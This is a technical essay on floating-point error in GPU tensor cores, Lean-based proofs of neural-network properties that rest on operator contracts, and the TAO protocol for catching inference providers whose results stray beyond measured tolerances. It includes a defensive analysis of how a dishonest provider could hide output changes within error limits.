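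Their results confirmed much of the earlier work but corrected its description of the rounding mode. Rounding toward zero takes the exact sum and, if it isn't representable, moves to the next representable number toward zero. A tensor core instead truncates each term before adding them. The two methods are hard to tell apart when all the terms are positive, but they can differ when the signs are mixed. Suppose a V100 adds the single product −2^-24 to 1. The exact sum, 1 − 2^-24, is itself a 32-bit number, so rounding toward zero would return it unchanged. Truncation drops the product in step 3 and returns 1, which is farther from zero than the exact sum.

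Valpey and colleagues also settled the number of carry bits. Fasi et al. had shown that the V100's five-term adder has at least two and very probably three. They inferred the third because 1.875 + 1 + 1.5 + 1.75 + 1.875 came out as 8, whereas an adder with only two would have overflowed and returned 0. That inference relied on an assumption about how the unit positions the largest term. The formal model shows that the adder needs all three carry bits for full accuracy. Valpey and colleagues then used the model to compare two published algorithms that recover single-precision accuracy from half-precision tensor cores. The newer algorithm was designed to be more accurate, but it is less accurate for some inputs.

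Two groups have since built models meant to reproduce every output bit. In *MMA-Sim*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) model eight NVIDIA and two AMD architectures with nine algorithms. To find the order of summation, they set one term to a huge number, another to its negative, and all the rest to the same tiny number. A tiny term disappears if the unit adds it to a huge one before the two huge ones cancel, so the output shows how many terms joined the sum after the cancellation. Moving the huge numbers around revealed the whole order. They then compared each instruction's model with the hardware on more than a million sets of random matrices, and refined the model until every bit agreed.

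Mikaitis and Khattak did much the same for eleven NVIDIA GPUs released between 2017 and 2024, using ten million random vectors per test range and up to a hundred million in one case. The random tests revealed errors that their earlier targeted tests had missed. For half-precision inputs between −128 and 128, the results of a model built only from the targeted tests differed from the V100's on 22.5% of vectors, the A100's on 15.5% and the H100's on 13%. The refined models had no mismatches.

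Most of these mismatches arose because the unit doesn't put products into standard floating-point form before it aligns them, which nobody had thought to test for. The sum therefore depends on each product's factors as well as its value. On a V100, 1.5 × 1.5 plus two products of 2^-23 gives 2.25 + 2^-22, but 1 × 2.25 plus the same two products gives 2.25. In the unit's internal form, 1.5 × 1.5 has exponent 0 and 1 × 2.25 has exponent 1, so the small terms lose one more binary place in the second sum.

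The models also showed that the H100's dedicated instruction for 8-bit inputs keeps only 13 binary places, although its output format is 32-bit. Another instruction on the same GPU converts the 8-bit inputs to half precision and sends them through the 16-bit unit, which keeps 25. A contract that names the GPU and the number format but not the instruction would not specify which arithmetic applies. Both groups found that the next generation, Blackwell, is more precise for 8-bit inputs, keeping 25 places.

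AMD's matrix cores use different arithmetic, which changed with each of the three generations that Khattak and colleagues modelled. For half-precision inputs, the MI100 adds four products and the running total exactly, then rounds once, to nearest. The MI210 and MI250 add the products in pairs with standard 32-bit additions, but replace very small numbers with zero. The MI300 series aligns and truncates eight products much as NVIDIA's units do, then adds the running total. When it aligns that total, it rounds toward minus infinity, so it treats positive and negative numbers differently. All three generations would return the exact result for both sums in the table above if the 1 is the running total.

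### When a smaller input gives a larger sum

If one term of a sum gets smaller, the sum should get smaller or stay the same. Ordinary floating-point addition has this property, called monotonicity, as long as the order of the additions is fixed, but Fasi et al. found that tensor cores lack it. On a V100, 1 plus four products of 2^-24 gives 1. Replacing the 1 with 1 − 2^-24, the next smaller 32-bit number, raises the result to 1 + 2^-23.

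This happens because the unit keeps a fixed number of places, counted from the largest term. The exponent of 1 − 2^-24 is one lower than that of 1, so those places reach down to 2^-24 and none of the four products is lost. The total is 1 + 3 × 2^-24. A conventional adder would have converted the sum to floating-point form as soon as it reached 1, then lost the remaining products. The tensor core holds the overflow in its carry bits and truncates the total only at the end, to 1 + 2^-23.

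Extra precision has not removed the effect, because the groups have grown along with it. Jiang and Zheng (2025), in *A Formal Characterization of Non-Monotonicity in Tensor Cores*, a student poster, varied the number of terms n and the number of extra bits p in an SMT model. They found, and checked with the solver, that non-monotonic results are possible only if

p ≤ ⌊log2(n − 1) − 2⌋.

If the running total counts as a term, the V100 has n = 5 and p = 0, the A100 has n = 9 and p = 1, and the H100 has n = 17 and p = 2. All three are exactly at the threshold, so one more bit would have made each monotonic. The V100 example also works on the A100 with eight products of 2^-25 and on the H100 with sixteen products of 2^-26. Jiang and Zheng's formula gives a largest drop of 2^-23 on all three GPUs when the largest term has exponent 0.

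An error of that size is harmless to most networks, but it breaks an assumption that verifiers rely on. Interval methods evaluate a sum at both ends of a range and assume that every value in between gives a result between those two. On a V100, if the four products are fixed and the running total ranges from 1 − 2^-24 to 1, the lower end gives 1 + 2^-23 and the upper end gives 1, so the computed lower bound is above the upper bound. Szász and colleagues showed that following the deployed order of operations is enough for ordinary additions, but here the verifier also has to widen the interval by an error bound for the tensor core.

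### An error bound for the adder as built

The classical contract for a dot product of 4,096 terms allows an error of about 0.00024 times the sum of the absolute products. A V100's tensor cores can exceed this. Suppose the first product is 1, each of the other 4,095 is slightly less than 2^-23, and the kernel adds them all to one running total. The tensor core drops every small product and returns 1. The exact sum is about 1.00049, so the error is about twice what the contract allows. On an A100, if the small products instead come in groups of eight, with seven just below 2^-24 and one just below 2^-23, the error exceeds the limit by about an eighth. The hardware works as designed in both cases, so the contract is wrong for these tensor cores.

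A correct bound follows from counting the cuts. Let S be the sum of the absolute values of all n products, f the number of binary places that the unit keeps, b the number of products per step, and m the number of steps, which is n/b rounded up. In each step, the unit truncates b products and the running total. The term with the largest exponent is no larger than S, so each of these n + m cuts loses less than 2^-f × S. Cutting the total to 24 significant bits at the end of each step loses less than 2^-23 × S, and this happens m times. Therefore, if nothing overflows or underflows,

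|computed − exact| ≤ ((n + m) × 2^-f + m × 2^-23) × S.

The running total cannot exceed S, because truncation rounds every number toward zero. The formula therefore doesn't need the classical bound's denominator, 1 − nu, which accounts for rounding errors that inflate the partial sums.

*Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) uses a simpler version of the bound in a tool that tests GPU kernels. The paper applies the coarser error of 2^-23 to every truncation, which gives (n + 2m) × 2^-23 × S, plus a small allowance for underflow. An earlier analysis, *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024), treats the products as exact, which reduces the classical bound's factor of n to n − 1. For long sums, this improvement is negligible compared with the effect of truncation.

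With the widths and group sizes that Mikaitis and Khattak found, the more detailed formula gives the following limits for n = 4,096, as multiples of S:

| Unit | Binary places kept | Products per step | Error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly rounded 32-bit additions | – | – | 0.00024 |
| V100, 16-bit inputs | 23 | 4 | 0.00073 |
| A100, 16-bit inputs | 24 | 8 | 0.00034 |
| H100 and B200, 16-bit inputs | 25 | 16 | 0.00016 |
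| H100, dedicated 8-bit unit | 13 | 32 | 0.52 |
| B200 (Blackwell), dedicated 8-bit unit | 25 | 32 | 0.00014 |

For 16-bit inputs, the bounds differ only modestly from the classical one. The V100's bound is three times the classical bound, while the H100's is lower than the classical bound because its extra bits more than make up for the truncation. The classical bound therefore holds for an H100 with 16-bit inputs, although the usual proof of it does not apply.

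The H100's dedicated 8-bit unit, by contrast, returns 1 when the first product is 1 and the other 4,095 are each 2^-14, although the exact sum is about 1.25. Mikaitis and Khattak point out that the technical report on the language model DeepSeek-V3 addresses this problem for the H800, a variant of the H100. A kernel can reduce the error by moving partial sums out of the tensor core at intervals and adding them with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but then the bound also depends on the kernel.

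Truncation also rules out a popular way to get smaller bounds, which assumes that rounding errors are as likely to be positive as negative. Such errors tend to cancel, so the probable error of a sum of n terms grows with the square root of n rather than with n. Truncation pushes every positive term down, so the errors add up. Shi measured a bias toward zero on both GPUs tested, an A100 and an RTX PRO 6000 (a Blackwell workstation card), and therefore uses the worst-case value for tensor-core errors. Khattak and colleagues saw the effect in simulations that emulated high-precision matrix products with low-precision units. The B200's error was consistently larger than that of the AMD units and grew with the length of the sums, which they attribute to truncation of the final result.

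More internal bits don't guarantee a more accurate answer either. In a similar experiment with half-precision inputs, Mikaitis and Khattak found that the V100 model's error was a hundred times smaller than that of the newer GPUs' models at a length of one million. They suspect that the V100's cruder sum happened to be above the true value, so truncation brought it closer. Switching the B200 model to round-to-nearest improved its result, which fits this explanation.

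Defenders of contracts have an easy repair. A limit of 3nu × S holds for 16-bit inputs on every unit in the table, so one contract can cover NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from 2017 to 2024. It also covers the case that Murray left to future work. For the 3,072-input first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, which had no useful bound in pure 16-bit arithmetic, the limit is now about 0.00055 × S, plus one ordinary rounding if the layer stores its output in 16 bits. The argument for how errors propagate from layer to layer stays the same.

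The other side can reply that nobody could have found the 3 in NVIDIA's documentation. Deriving it required knowing the group size, the number of places and the points at which the unit truncates. Someone who extended the same contract to 8-bit inputs on an H100 would have been wrong by a factor of about 700, and could not have detected the error from the number format.

I think both points are correct, but they don't show that proofs need models down to the silicon. The bound requires a hardware model, but that model consists of five steps and two numbers per unit, with no registers, scheduling or gates. NVIDIA could make most of the reverse engineering unnecessary by publishing those numbers and committing to them. Until then, we can trust the contract only as far as we have evidence that the five steps describe what the circuit does on every input.

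### What testing leaves open

The largest tests behind that evidence covered 10^8 inputs, a tiny fraction of those possible. Mikaitis and Khattak argue that the circuit's simplicity makes up for much of the limited coverage, since truncation removes many of the odd cases that a more careful adder would have to handle.

The history of the models gives some reason for caution. After Mikaitis and Khattak published their software, a user, Ivan Komarov, reported a mismatch in two formats with a wide exponent range. When all the products are extremely small, the A100 stops lowering the common exponent at −132 and drops whatever lies too far below it. A model without this rule disagreed with the A100 on only 0.006% of random vectors from one range of tiny inputs, and on none from another. Khattak and colleagues' model of AMD's MI300 passed at least a million tests in each format after two rounds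 of corrections. A further 1.25 million half-precision tests then found one more mismatch, which led them to an extra rounding step they had missed.

The final version passed ten million tests in that format. Khattak and colleagues calculate that, if every mismatch rate is equally plausible beforehand, then after N tests without a mismatch one can be 99.9999% certain that the rate is below about 13.8/N, or 1.4 in a million for this model. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 4.3 billion dot products of length 16, so a rate at that limit would still produce about 6,000 mismatches in a single multiplication. The calculation also assumes that real inputs resemble the random test inputs, which is a poor assumption if someone has chosen the inputs to cause mismatches.

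An error bound can hold despite many of these gaps, and may still hold when the model behind it gets the last bit wrong. The features that random testing revealed in NVIDIA's units would not have invalidated such a bound. The unnormalised products make the units slightly more accurate than earlier models implied, and the rule about tiny exponents matters only for numbers that an underflow allowance has to cover anyway.

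A bound inferred from tests can still be wrong, as Shi discovered. The first version of the testing tool underestimated the loss per group of products. In a stress test on the A100, with one large product and many others more than 2^24 times smaller, the unit dropped the small ones and the error reached 1.97 times the supposed limit. The corrected formula bounded the error in all 240 configurations of that test. Shi describes calibrating each GPU as evidence for the hardware assumption, "not a proof", and repeats the calibration for every new GPU and compiler version.

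The models also cover only individual instructions. A matrix multiplication in one of NVIDIA's libraries uses many tensor-core instructions, and the library chooses among several algorithms according to the shape and format of the matrices. Mikaitis and Khattak's toolbox runs every dot product through a single simulated unit and isn't designed to match any of those algorithms. Predicting an operator's exact output, rather than bounding its error, therefore requires modeling the kernel too.

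Only a proof about the circuit could show that it follows the five steps on every input. The vendors have the circuit design, but they verify these units in private.

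## TorchLean: proofs that stop at an operator contract

A developer who cannot see the circuit can still state exactly what a proof assumes about it. TorchLean, a Lean system by George and colleagues, takes this approach further than any other working system covered here. It defines the network mathematically, proves theorems about that definition, and names each assumption about the GPU.

Lean has a small program that checks each step of a proof, but it cannot analyze a compiled GPU kernel. TorchLean's theorems about GPU runs therefore take the form "if the GPU's result agrees with this definition, then the following holds". The usefulness of such a theorem depends on whether a real GPU meets that condition.

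### One graph with several meanings

TorchLean can interpret the same computation graph over the reals, intervals or 32-bit numbers because it defines each operator without fixing the number type.

Suppose a layer computes 10x − 1 and replaces negative results with zero. Let x be the 32-bit number nearest to 0.1, which is slightly larger than 0.1. Over the reals, the layer returns 2^-26, or about 0.000000015. In 32-bit arithmetic, 10x rounds to 1, so the layer returns 0. If we know only that x lies between 0 and 0.2, the interval version returns [0, 1], which contains both answers.

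TorchLean has two models of 32-bit arithmetic. IEEE32Exec works on bit patterns, including those for infinities and NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid operation such as 0/0), and Lean can run it as a program. FP32 performs each operation on real numbers and then rounds, which makes it easier to use in proofs but leaves out infinities and NaN.

Several theorems connect these meanings. For intervals, George and colleagues prove that if every input lies in its interval, the value at every node lies in that node's interval. The proof goes through the graph in order and uses one rule per operator, so it covers only operators for which someone has proved a rule. For the two 32-bit models, they prove that IEEE32Exec and FP32 give the same number for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root, minimum and maximum, and any expression built from these. They also bound the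 difference between FP32 and the exact real-number answer by adding up the rounding errors along the graph. TorchLean's *Float32 Soundness* lists versions of this result for linear layers and small networks, including one that widens a real-number interval enough to cover the 32-bit run of a two-layer ReLU network.

The theorem about the two 32-bit models holds only for finite runs, in which no step overflows or produces NaN. For example, a softmax that computes e^89 overflows in 32-bit arithmetic because the result is larger than the largest 32-bit number. The usual implementation avoids this by subtracting the largest score before exponentiating. The user has to show separately that a run stays finite, for example with an overflow test like Murray's.

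None of these theorems is about GPUs. George and colleagues list the link from IEEE32Exec to real hardware as an external assumption in their table of what they prove and what they assume.

### A GPU finds the bounds and a small program checks them

Finding a good bound on a network's output takes far more work than checking one. CROWN-family verifiers enclose each neuron between two linear functions of the input, and the stronger ones adjust the slopes of these functions until the bound on the output is tight enough. TorchLean leaves this search to an outside program, the producer, which can run on a GPU. The producer writes its bounds to a file, called a certificate, and a checker written in Lean checks the file node by node.

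At each node, the checker makes sure the shapes match, recomputes the bound from the bounds of the node's inputs, and compares the result with the claimed bound. In the interval version, a claimed bound may be looser than the recomputed one but not tighter. Finally, the checker tests the property itself. For robustness, the lower bound on the winning score must exceed the upper bound on every other score.

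Suppose the input z of a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 3. The line (3/4)z + 3/4 lies on or above the ReLU function everywhere in that range, and any line s × z with s between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The best s depends on the rest of the network, and the producer spends its time looking for it. If a GPU error leads to a poor slope that is still between 0 and 1, the bound is true but may be too loose to prove anything. A slope of 1.2 would give a false bound, so the checker rejects the certificate.

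The GPU is therefore no longer in the trusted base, the set of components whose failure could lead someone to accept a false claim about the graph. Even if its tensor cores truncate, its kernels contain data races, or the chip is defective, the worst it can do is waste time.

The published experiments are small. George and colleagues certified a linear classifier for 8 × 8 images of digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.02. The classifier labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 as robust, taking 0.032 milliseconds per image on average. Some of the other images may be robust too, because the test bounds each score separately, without accounting for how the same change in the image affects all of them.

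A harder test used 30 problems about MNIST networks in the format of the neural network competition. In Lean, plain interval bounds proved none of them, and CROWN-style bounds proved 6 in 22.6 seconds. Importing optimised slopes from an outside tool cut the time to 14.2 seconds but proved no more problems. The outside tool bounded 13, in 8.4 seconds on a CPU and 7.7 seconds on an A100. Because that tool is untrusted, its 13 results don't count as proved until Lean checks a full certificate for them. George and colleagues suggest that slopes alone are not enough, and that the certificates should also contain better bounds for the intermediate nodes or split the input region.

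Even the 6 results checked in Lean are weaker than a Lean proof. That test used Lean's built-in 64-bit floating-point numbers, which run directly on the processor and which the proof checker cannot reason about. The trusted base therefore includes the CPU's arithmetic, along with the Python script that translates each network and property for Lean. Rounding in the certificate checker also matters. In a separate stress test, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic failed to enclose the exact result of an addition, while directed rounding enclosed it. *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, TorchLean's current overview, states that an accepted certificate gives a guarantee only together with a theorem that the certificate checker is sound, and that it becomes a Lean proof only when the proof checker has confirmed the acceptance.

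The pattern also doesn't catch errors on the GPU that later runs the network. Suppose the checker correctly certifies that the graph gives the label 7 to every image in a ball. If a faulty kernel on the deployed GPU outputs 1 for one of those images, the certificate is still true because it describes only the graph. The producer's mistakes are harmless because the checker verifies everything the producer claims, but the deployed GPU's labels come with no certificate to check.

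One could avoid the GPU by running the network in IEEE32Exec, where the theorems apply directly, but this is extremely slow. In another experiment, George and colleagues trained a neural controller together with a Lyapunov function, which shows that the controlled system is stable if it decreases as the system moves. One stage of the training searches for states where this condition fails. Starting from the same weights, a small version of this stage took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds (20 minutes) in TorchLean under IEEE32Exec. The two runs also found different numbers of candidate failures (9 out of 10 in PyTorch, 7 out of 10 in TorchLean). The difference in speed reflects the software as well as the arithmetic, but a factor of 80,000 rules out this route for any large network.

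### The contract for one matrix multiplication

Anyone who wants a theorem about a fast 32-bit run therefore has to assume something about the GPU. Batched matrix multiplication, which multiplies many pairs of matrices in one call, is a good example. On the Lean side it is a function with a name and a type but no body. The body is C and CUDA code that allocates memory on the GPU and calls NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. George and colleagues write the contract for such a call as

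native(A, B) ≈ bmm(A, B),

where the left side is the GPU's result and the right side is the operator's 32-bit definition. It applies only under stated conditions on the shape and number type of the arrays, their layout, the device memory, aliasing (whether arrays overlap in memory), the rounding mode, the order of the additions, and determinism.

TorchLean's *Pure specifications for CUDA float32 kernels* defines the right side. For each entry of the result, the definition goes through the n products in order, rounds each product, adds it to a running total and rounds the total. The page also replaces the approximation sign with a much stronger assumption, NativeBmmAgreement, which requires every entry from the GPU to match the definition bit for bit. A short theorem then concludes that the GPU's result equals the definition. The theorem does little more than restate the assumption, but it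 lets every other theorem about the definition apply to the GPU's result.

The main conditions have quite different kinds of support, as TorchLean's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries* and the paper describe them:

| Condition | What Lean contributes | Evidence about the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, number type, device | A wrapper checks them before the call | None needed beyond trust in the wrapper |
| Layout (cuBLAS stores matrices by column, TorchLean by row) | Exact definition of every index | Tests against a CPU version |
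| Rounding of single operations | Proved error bound, if the GPU's bits match IEEE32Exec | Tests on sample values |
| Order of additions, use of fused multiply-add | Definition of one fixed order | Assumed for cuBLAS |
| Same result on every run | Definition with only one possible result | Repeat tests, for the deterministic kernels only |
| Memory safety and synchronisation | Nothing | Tests under NVIDIA's memory and race detectors |
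| Aliasing | Nothing | Recorded as a condition |

TorchLean's *CUDA float32 contract* assumes that the GPU's addition, multiplication, division, fused multiply-add and square root return the same bits as IEEE32Exec. Given this assumption, a Lean proof bounds each operation's rounding error at half the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers when the result is finite. The assumption is slightly too strong because it covers all inputs, including NaN, and IEEE 754 does not fully determine the bit pattern of a NaN result. A GPU could therefore get every ordinary calculation right and still violate the contract. Restricting the assumption to finite numbers would fix this, and the paper's sketch of a similar contract does so for addition and multiplication.

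Some of TorchLean's own kernels let many threads add to the same total in whatever order they arrive, so the last bits can change from run to run. TorchLean's *Deterministic Reductions Mode* describes a slower option that fixes the order. A kernel needs a fixed order to satisfy a bit-for-bit contract.

The theorems assume the agreement contracts as hypotheses rather than adding them to Lean as axioms. If a contract is false for some GPU, the theorems that depend on it don't apply to that GPU, but the rest of the library is unaffected. A false axiom would be much worse because it could make any statement provable. TorchLean's *Trusted CUDA Runtime Boundary* describes the one axiom its GPU code needs, which is only that the type of GPU buffers has at least one member.

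A proof in Lean can also sound as if it covers more than it does. TorchLean includes a proof that FlashAttention, a fast way to compute attention in small tiles, equals ordinary attention. In the paper's simplified listing, the fused operator is *defined* as ordinary attention and ignores the tile sizes, so the equality is true by definition. The project also proves the equality for a tiled version of the operator. Both results concern mathematical definitions. The evidence for the GPU kernel that computes attention is a set of tests against the CPU, as George and colleagues acknowledge.

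### How large an error does "approximately" allow?

A contract can support a guarantee about a whole network only if it sets a definite bound on each operator's error, because each layer's error bound depends on the bounds of the layers before it. The paper's contract for matrix multiplication allows either bitwise equality or "an explicit tolerance", but the paper gives no tolerance for any GPU operator.

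In the earlier example of three layers with gain 10, a local error of 10^-6 led to a total error of at most 0.000111. If a test accepts a GPU kernel whenever its results are within 10^-4 of the CPU's, and we add this tolerance to each layer's local error, the bound rises to about 0.011. The margin in the real-number proof then has to be about a hundred times larger. Even then, the tolerance is only known to hold for the inputs that someone tested.

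Requiring exact equality avoids the problem, since a tolerance of zero adds nothing to the error of any layer, but fast libraries are unlikely to satisfy it. We can write the layer 10x − 1 from above as a dot product of (−1, 10) with (1, x). TorchLean's definition starts with −1, rounds 10x to 1, adds the two and gets 0. A GPU that uses fused multiply-add skips the rounding of 10x and gets 2^-26, which is the exact answer. This result is more accurate, but it violates the contract, so TorchLean's theorem doesn't cover it. The documentation notes that cuBLAS may use a different order or fused operations, and suggests that the definition could follow the behavior NVIDIA documents. As the previous section showed, NVIDIA documents very little about tensor cores. TorchLean offers no proofs for tensor cores or mixed precision.

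For other operators, such as exp and tanh, the contract gives no numerical bound on the GPU side. IEEE 754 does not require a particular rounding for these functions, so their results depend on NVIDIA's math library. TorchLean treats that library's accuracy as an assumption about the toolchain. Attention uses softmax, which uses exp, so a bound for a transformer running on a GPU requires more than the contract for basic arithmetic.

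The classical dot-product bound would make a better contract for matrix multiplication, because it gives a definite error bound without fixing the order of additions. Any sufficiently accurate kernel would satisfy it, whatever its sequence of roundings. However, the error bound would be larger, and the contract could not support theorems that depend on exact bits.

TorchLean has since moved some way in this direction. According to its current overview, an automatic proof procedure can take an operator's Lean code and prove a bound on its rounding error for every IEEE format. Another result bounds the rounding error of a transformer block in any arithmetic that meets a stated error contract, if the user supplies limits on the weights and on the exact intermediate values. This kind of theorem doesn't require a particular order of additions or a description of the circuit, so it is close to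 what defenders of contracts have in mind.

Someone still has to establish that the GPU meets the error contract. The current version of TorchLean runs its standard GPU operators through LibTorch, the C++ library behind PyTorch, and according to the overview, the Lean proofs don't cover this code. The procedure that bounds rounding errors uses an operator's Lean definition, but the GPU runs LibTorch's implementation, which may use a different algorithm. The error bound in the contract therefore has to come from the vendor, from an analysis of the actual kernels, or from measurements on the GPU.

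## TAO: checking operator error bounds while the model runs

*TAO*, a system that Jianzhu Yao and colleagues presented at EuroSys in 2026, gets its error limits from measurements on GPUs. Users don't have to trust the provider to stay within those limits, because anyone with comparable hardware can rerun the model and challenge the result, and a provider whose numbers are too far off loses a deposit.

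Yao and colleagues consider a user who pays a provider to run an openly published model. The provider could save money by running a smaller model or rounding the weights more coarsely, and the user couldn't tell. Rerunning the model and requiring identical numbers would catch this, but it would also flag honest providers as cheating, because two types of GPU can round the same computation differently. TAO therefore accepts any result within a tolerance set for each operator.

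### Narrowing a dispute to one operator

Before the model goes into service, its owner publishes separate hashes of the weights, the computation graph and the tolerances. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, so nobody can later swap a weight, an operator or a tolerance unnoticed.

The provider runs the model on any GPU it likes and publishes a hash that covers the model, the input, the output and a description of the hardware and software. If nobody objects within a set period, the result becomes final and the provider gets paid.

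A challenger has to rerun the whole model. If the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance, the challenger opens a dispute, and the two sides search for the operator where their results first diverge:

1. The provider cuts the graph into N consecutive slices and publishes hashes of each slice's inputs and outputs.
2. The challenger reruns the slices and names the first one whose output is out of tolerance. This settles all the earlier slices, so both sides now agree on the inputs of the disputed one.
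3. The provider cuts that slice into N smaller ones, and the search continues until a single operator is left.

With N = 2, the search took 13 rounds for Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. For BERT-large, an older language model, raising N from 2 to 12 cut the number of rounds from about 11 to about 3. Across four models, the challenger's search with N = 2 required between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much arithmetic as one run of the model.

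Because both sides accept the disputed operator's inputs, only its own rounding matters, so the error bound doesn't grow from layer to layer.

If the provider's output for that operator is outside a worst-case bound on rounding error, the challenger can demand a proof that the output is within the bound, based on a reference run in standard 32-bit arithmetic. The provider loses if it can't supply the proof. If the output is within the worst-case bound but outside the tighter tolerance derived from measurements, a committee reruns the operator and votes. The vote is reliable only if most members are honest.

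Nobody checks most results. If challengers and auditors together check 5% of them, the penalty has to exceed about 20 times what the provider saves by cheating. TAO thus makes cheating unprofitable but still possible. The verdict also comes after the user has received the result, which is good enough for a payment dispute but too late if a machine has already acted on the output.

### Worst-case bounds and measured thresholds

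The worst-case bounds start from the usual assumption that each operation has a relative error of at most u. For softmax, Yao and colleagues follow the error through the subtraction, the exponentials, the sum and the division, adding the new rounding error at each step. They have similar rules for 35 other operators. For exponentials they use the maximum error that NVIDIA states, so this part of the bound depends on NVIDIA's figure being correct.

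Sums have a classical, deterministic bound and a probabilistic one. The probabilistic bound assumes that rounding errors are independent and average out to zero, which replaces the factor n with about 4√n. For our sum of 4,096 products, the bound drops from about 0.00024 to about 0.000015 times the sum of the absolute products. Under these assumptions, each sum has at least a 99.93% chance of staying within the bound. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has almost 17 million entries, so about 11,000 of them could exceed the bound without contradicting that guarantee.

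The measured tolerances, called empirical thresholds, come from running each model on 50 sample inputs and four types of NVIDIA GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). For each operator, Yao and colleagues compare the outputs of every pair of GPUs element by element and record the distribution of the differences, from the 1st percentile to the largest. At each percentile, they triple the highest value from any pair and any input to get the threshold. An output passes only if its differences stay below the threshold at every percentile. One element can be as far off as the threshold for the largest difference, but half of the elements must stay below the median threshold.

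For BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the measured errors are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds. Most measured errors on Qwen3-8B are around 10^-6 to 10^-5, while most bounds are around 10^-3 to 10^-2. For the image classifier ResNet-152, the measured errors and the bounds are both around 10^-5. The fourth model, the image generator Stable Diffusion, appears only in the cost measurements.

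### What an attacker can hide inside the limits

Yao and colleagues also simulated a dishonest provider who knows the model, the input and every limit, and who can slightly change the output of any operator. The provider picks a target, which is either a wrong label or a different next token (a word or piece of a word), and uses gradients to search for changes that put the target first without breaking a limit. Yao and colleagues sorted the targets into five groups by how far they trailed the winner. The table gives the success rate in the group where the attack worked best:

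| Limit | ResNet-152 | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Worst-case bound, probabilistic | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Worst-case bound, deterministic | 0% | 58.6% | 12.6% |

The empirical thresholds stopped every attack, even when tripled in width. They also raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, although the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence. Only the deterministic bound follows from the rounding model without assumptions about probabilities, but it is also the bound that let the attacker change more than half of BERT-large's answers in the worst group.

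The 0% attack success rate for Qwen3-8B is less reassuring than it looks because Yao and colleagues picked the target tokens at random within each group. The reported averages imply that even the nearest group trailed the winning token by about 18 logits, which made those tokens tens of millions of times less likely. No attack closed this gap under the empirical thresholds, but the failed attacks narrowed it by 0.77 logits on average, and by 2.05 with thresholds three times as wide.

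Swapping the model's first choice for its second often takes less than that. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a much smaller Qwen model on Wikipedia text and found that the top two tokens were less than 0.5 points apart at 32% of the steps. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, and raising the runner-up's score may be harder than raising a random token's. Still, the attack tests don't show that TAO would stop such a swap.

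TAO's protection here is economic, because the computation needed to find suitable changes costs more than the provider earns from the job. This deters a provider who wants to save money, but not someone for whom a particular answer is worth more than the fee.

### What TAO assumes about the hardware

TAO assumes that the hardware follows IEEE 754 and rounds to nearest. The experiments used 32-bit arithmetic and disabled TF32, a shortened format that lets tensor cores multiply 32-bit matrices. The matrix multiplications therefore ran on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, where the classical bound should hold.

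TAO added 0.3% to Qwen3-8B's latency. The increase comes from software settings that make each GPU reproduce its own results. It doesn't include the overhead of 32-bit arithmetic, which Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty say takes roughly twice the memory and computation of the usual 16-bit formats.

Providers usually serve language models in 16-bit or shorter formats on tensor cores, where the truncation described earlier undermines both worst-case formulas. A bound that is too small makes a robustness certificate false, whereas in TAO it causes an honest provider to be convicted. A bound derived for tensor cores would fix this, but deriving it requires knowing how the unit truncates.

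Empirical thresholds don't require that knowledge, because one can measure them on any GPU. But they would have to be much wider for bfloat16 (BF16), a common format for language models, because it has only 8 significant bits and so its unit roundoff is 65,536 times that of 32-bit arithmetic. Wider thresholds give an attacker more room to alter results undetected, and Yao and colleagues did not test how much more.

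*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) sets error bounds for single operators in BF16 and 8-bit formats. In tests with five models on a Blackwell GPU, none of 1.85 million blocks of honest matrix arithmetic exceeded its bound. The system is meant for models with secret weights. Outsiders can't rerun these models, so the provider gives a cryptographic proof that a random sample of the computation stayed within the bounds. At the default setting, a provider could get almost half of the computation wrong and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

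Song also measured how much work a provider could skip while staying within the error bounds. Attention gives most earlier tokens a very small weight, and omitting those tokens changes the output by no more than rounding does. On Qwen3-4B, skipping them could save 12–15% of the computation for a text of 4,000 tokens and 34–55% for texts of 16,000 to 32,000. These are upper limits, because they assume that the provider knows in advance which tokens to skip. Any check that allows for rounding differences must also allow this shortcut, unless it examines more than the output.

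The thresholds are estimates from 50 inputs, so an honest run on another input could exceed them. A new GPU type or library version can also change the results, so the owner has to calibrate again. More seriously, the thresholds measure only disagreement between GPUs. If all four GPU types shared a flaw, their results would agree, and a challenger whose GPU had the same flaw would have no reason to open a dispute. The reference run in the worst-case check might expose the flaw, but it happens only after someone opens a dispute.

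TAO works better against a fault in a single chip, since a working chip would give a different result. With TAO, users don't have to trust the provider and need less trust in its particular GPU, but they still have to trust the GPUs' shared design.

### One changed token changes the rest of the text

Under greedy decoding (temperature zero), a language model scores every possible token, adds the one with the highest score to the text, and repeats. As with a classifier's label, the choice is certain only if the highest score exceeds the second highest by more than 2E, where E is the error bound on each score. With a smaller gap, two GPUs that both satisfy the error bound can choose different tokens. From then on they are processing different texts, and the error bound no longer relates their outputs.

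Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example of one model answering one question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Once two outputs differ, they rarely match again. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B first one at a time and then under realistic traffic. The two outputs for each request typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most diverged again almost immediately.

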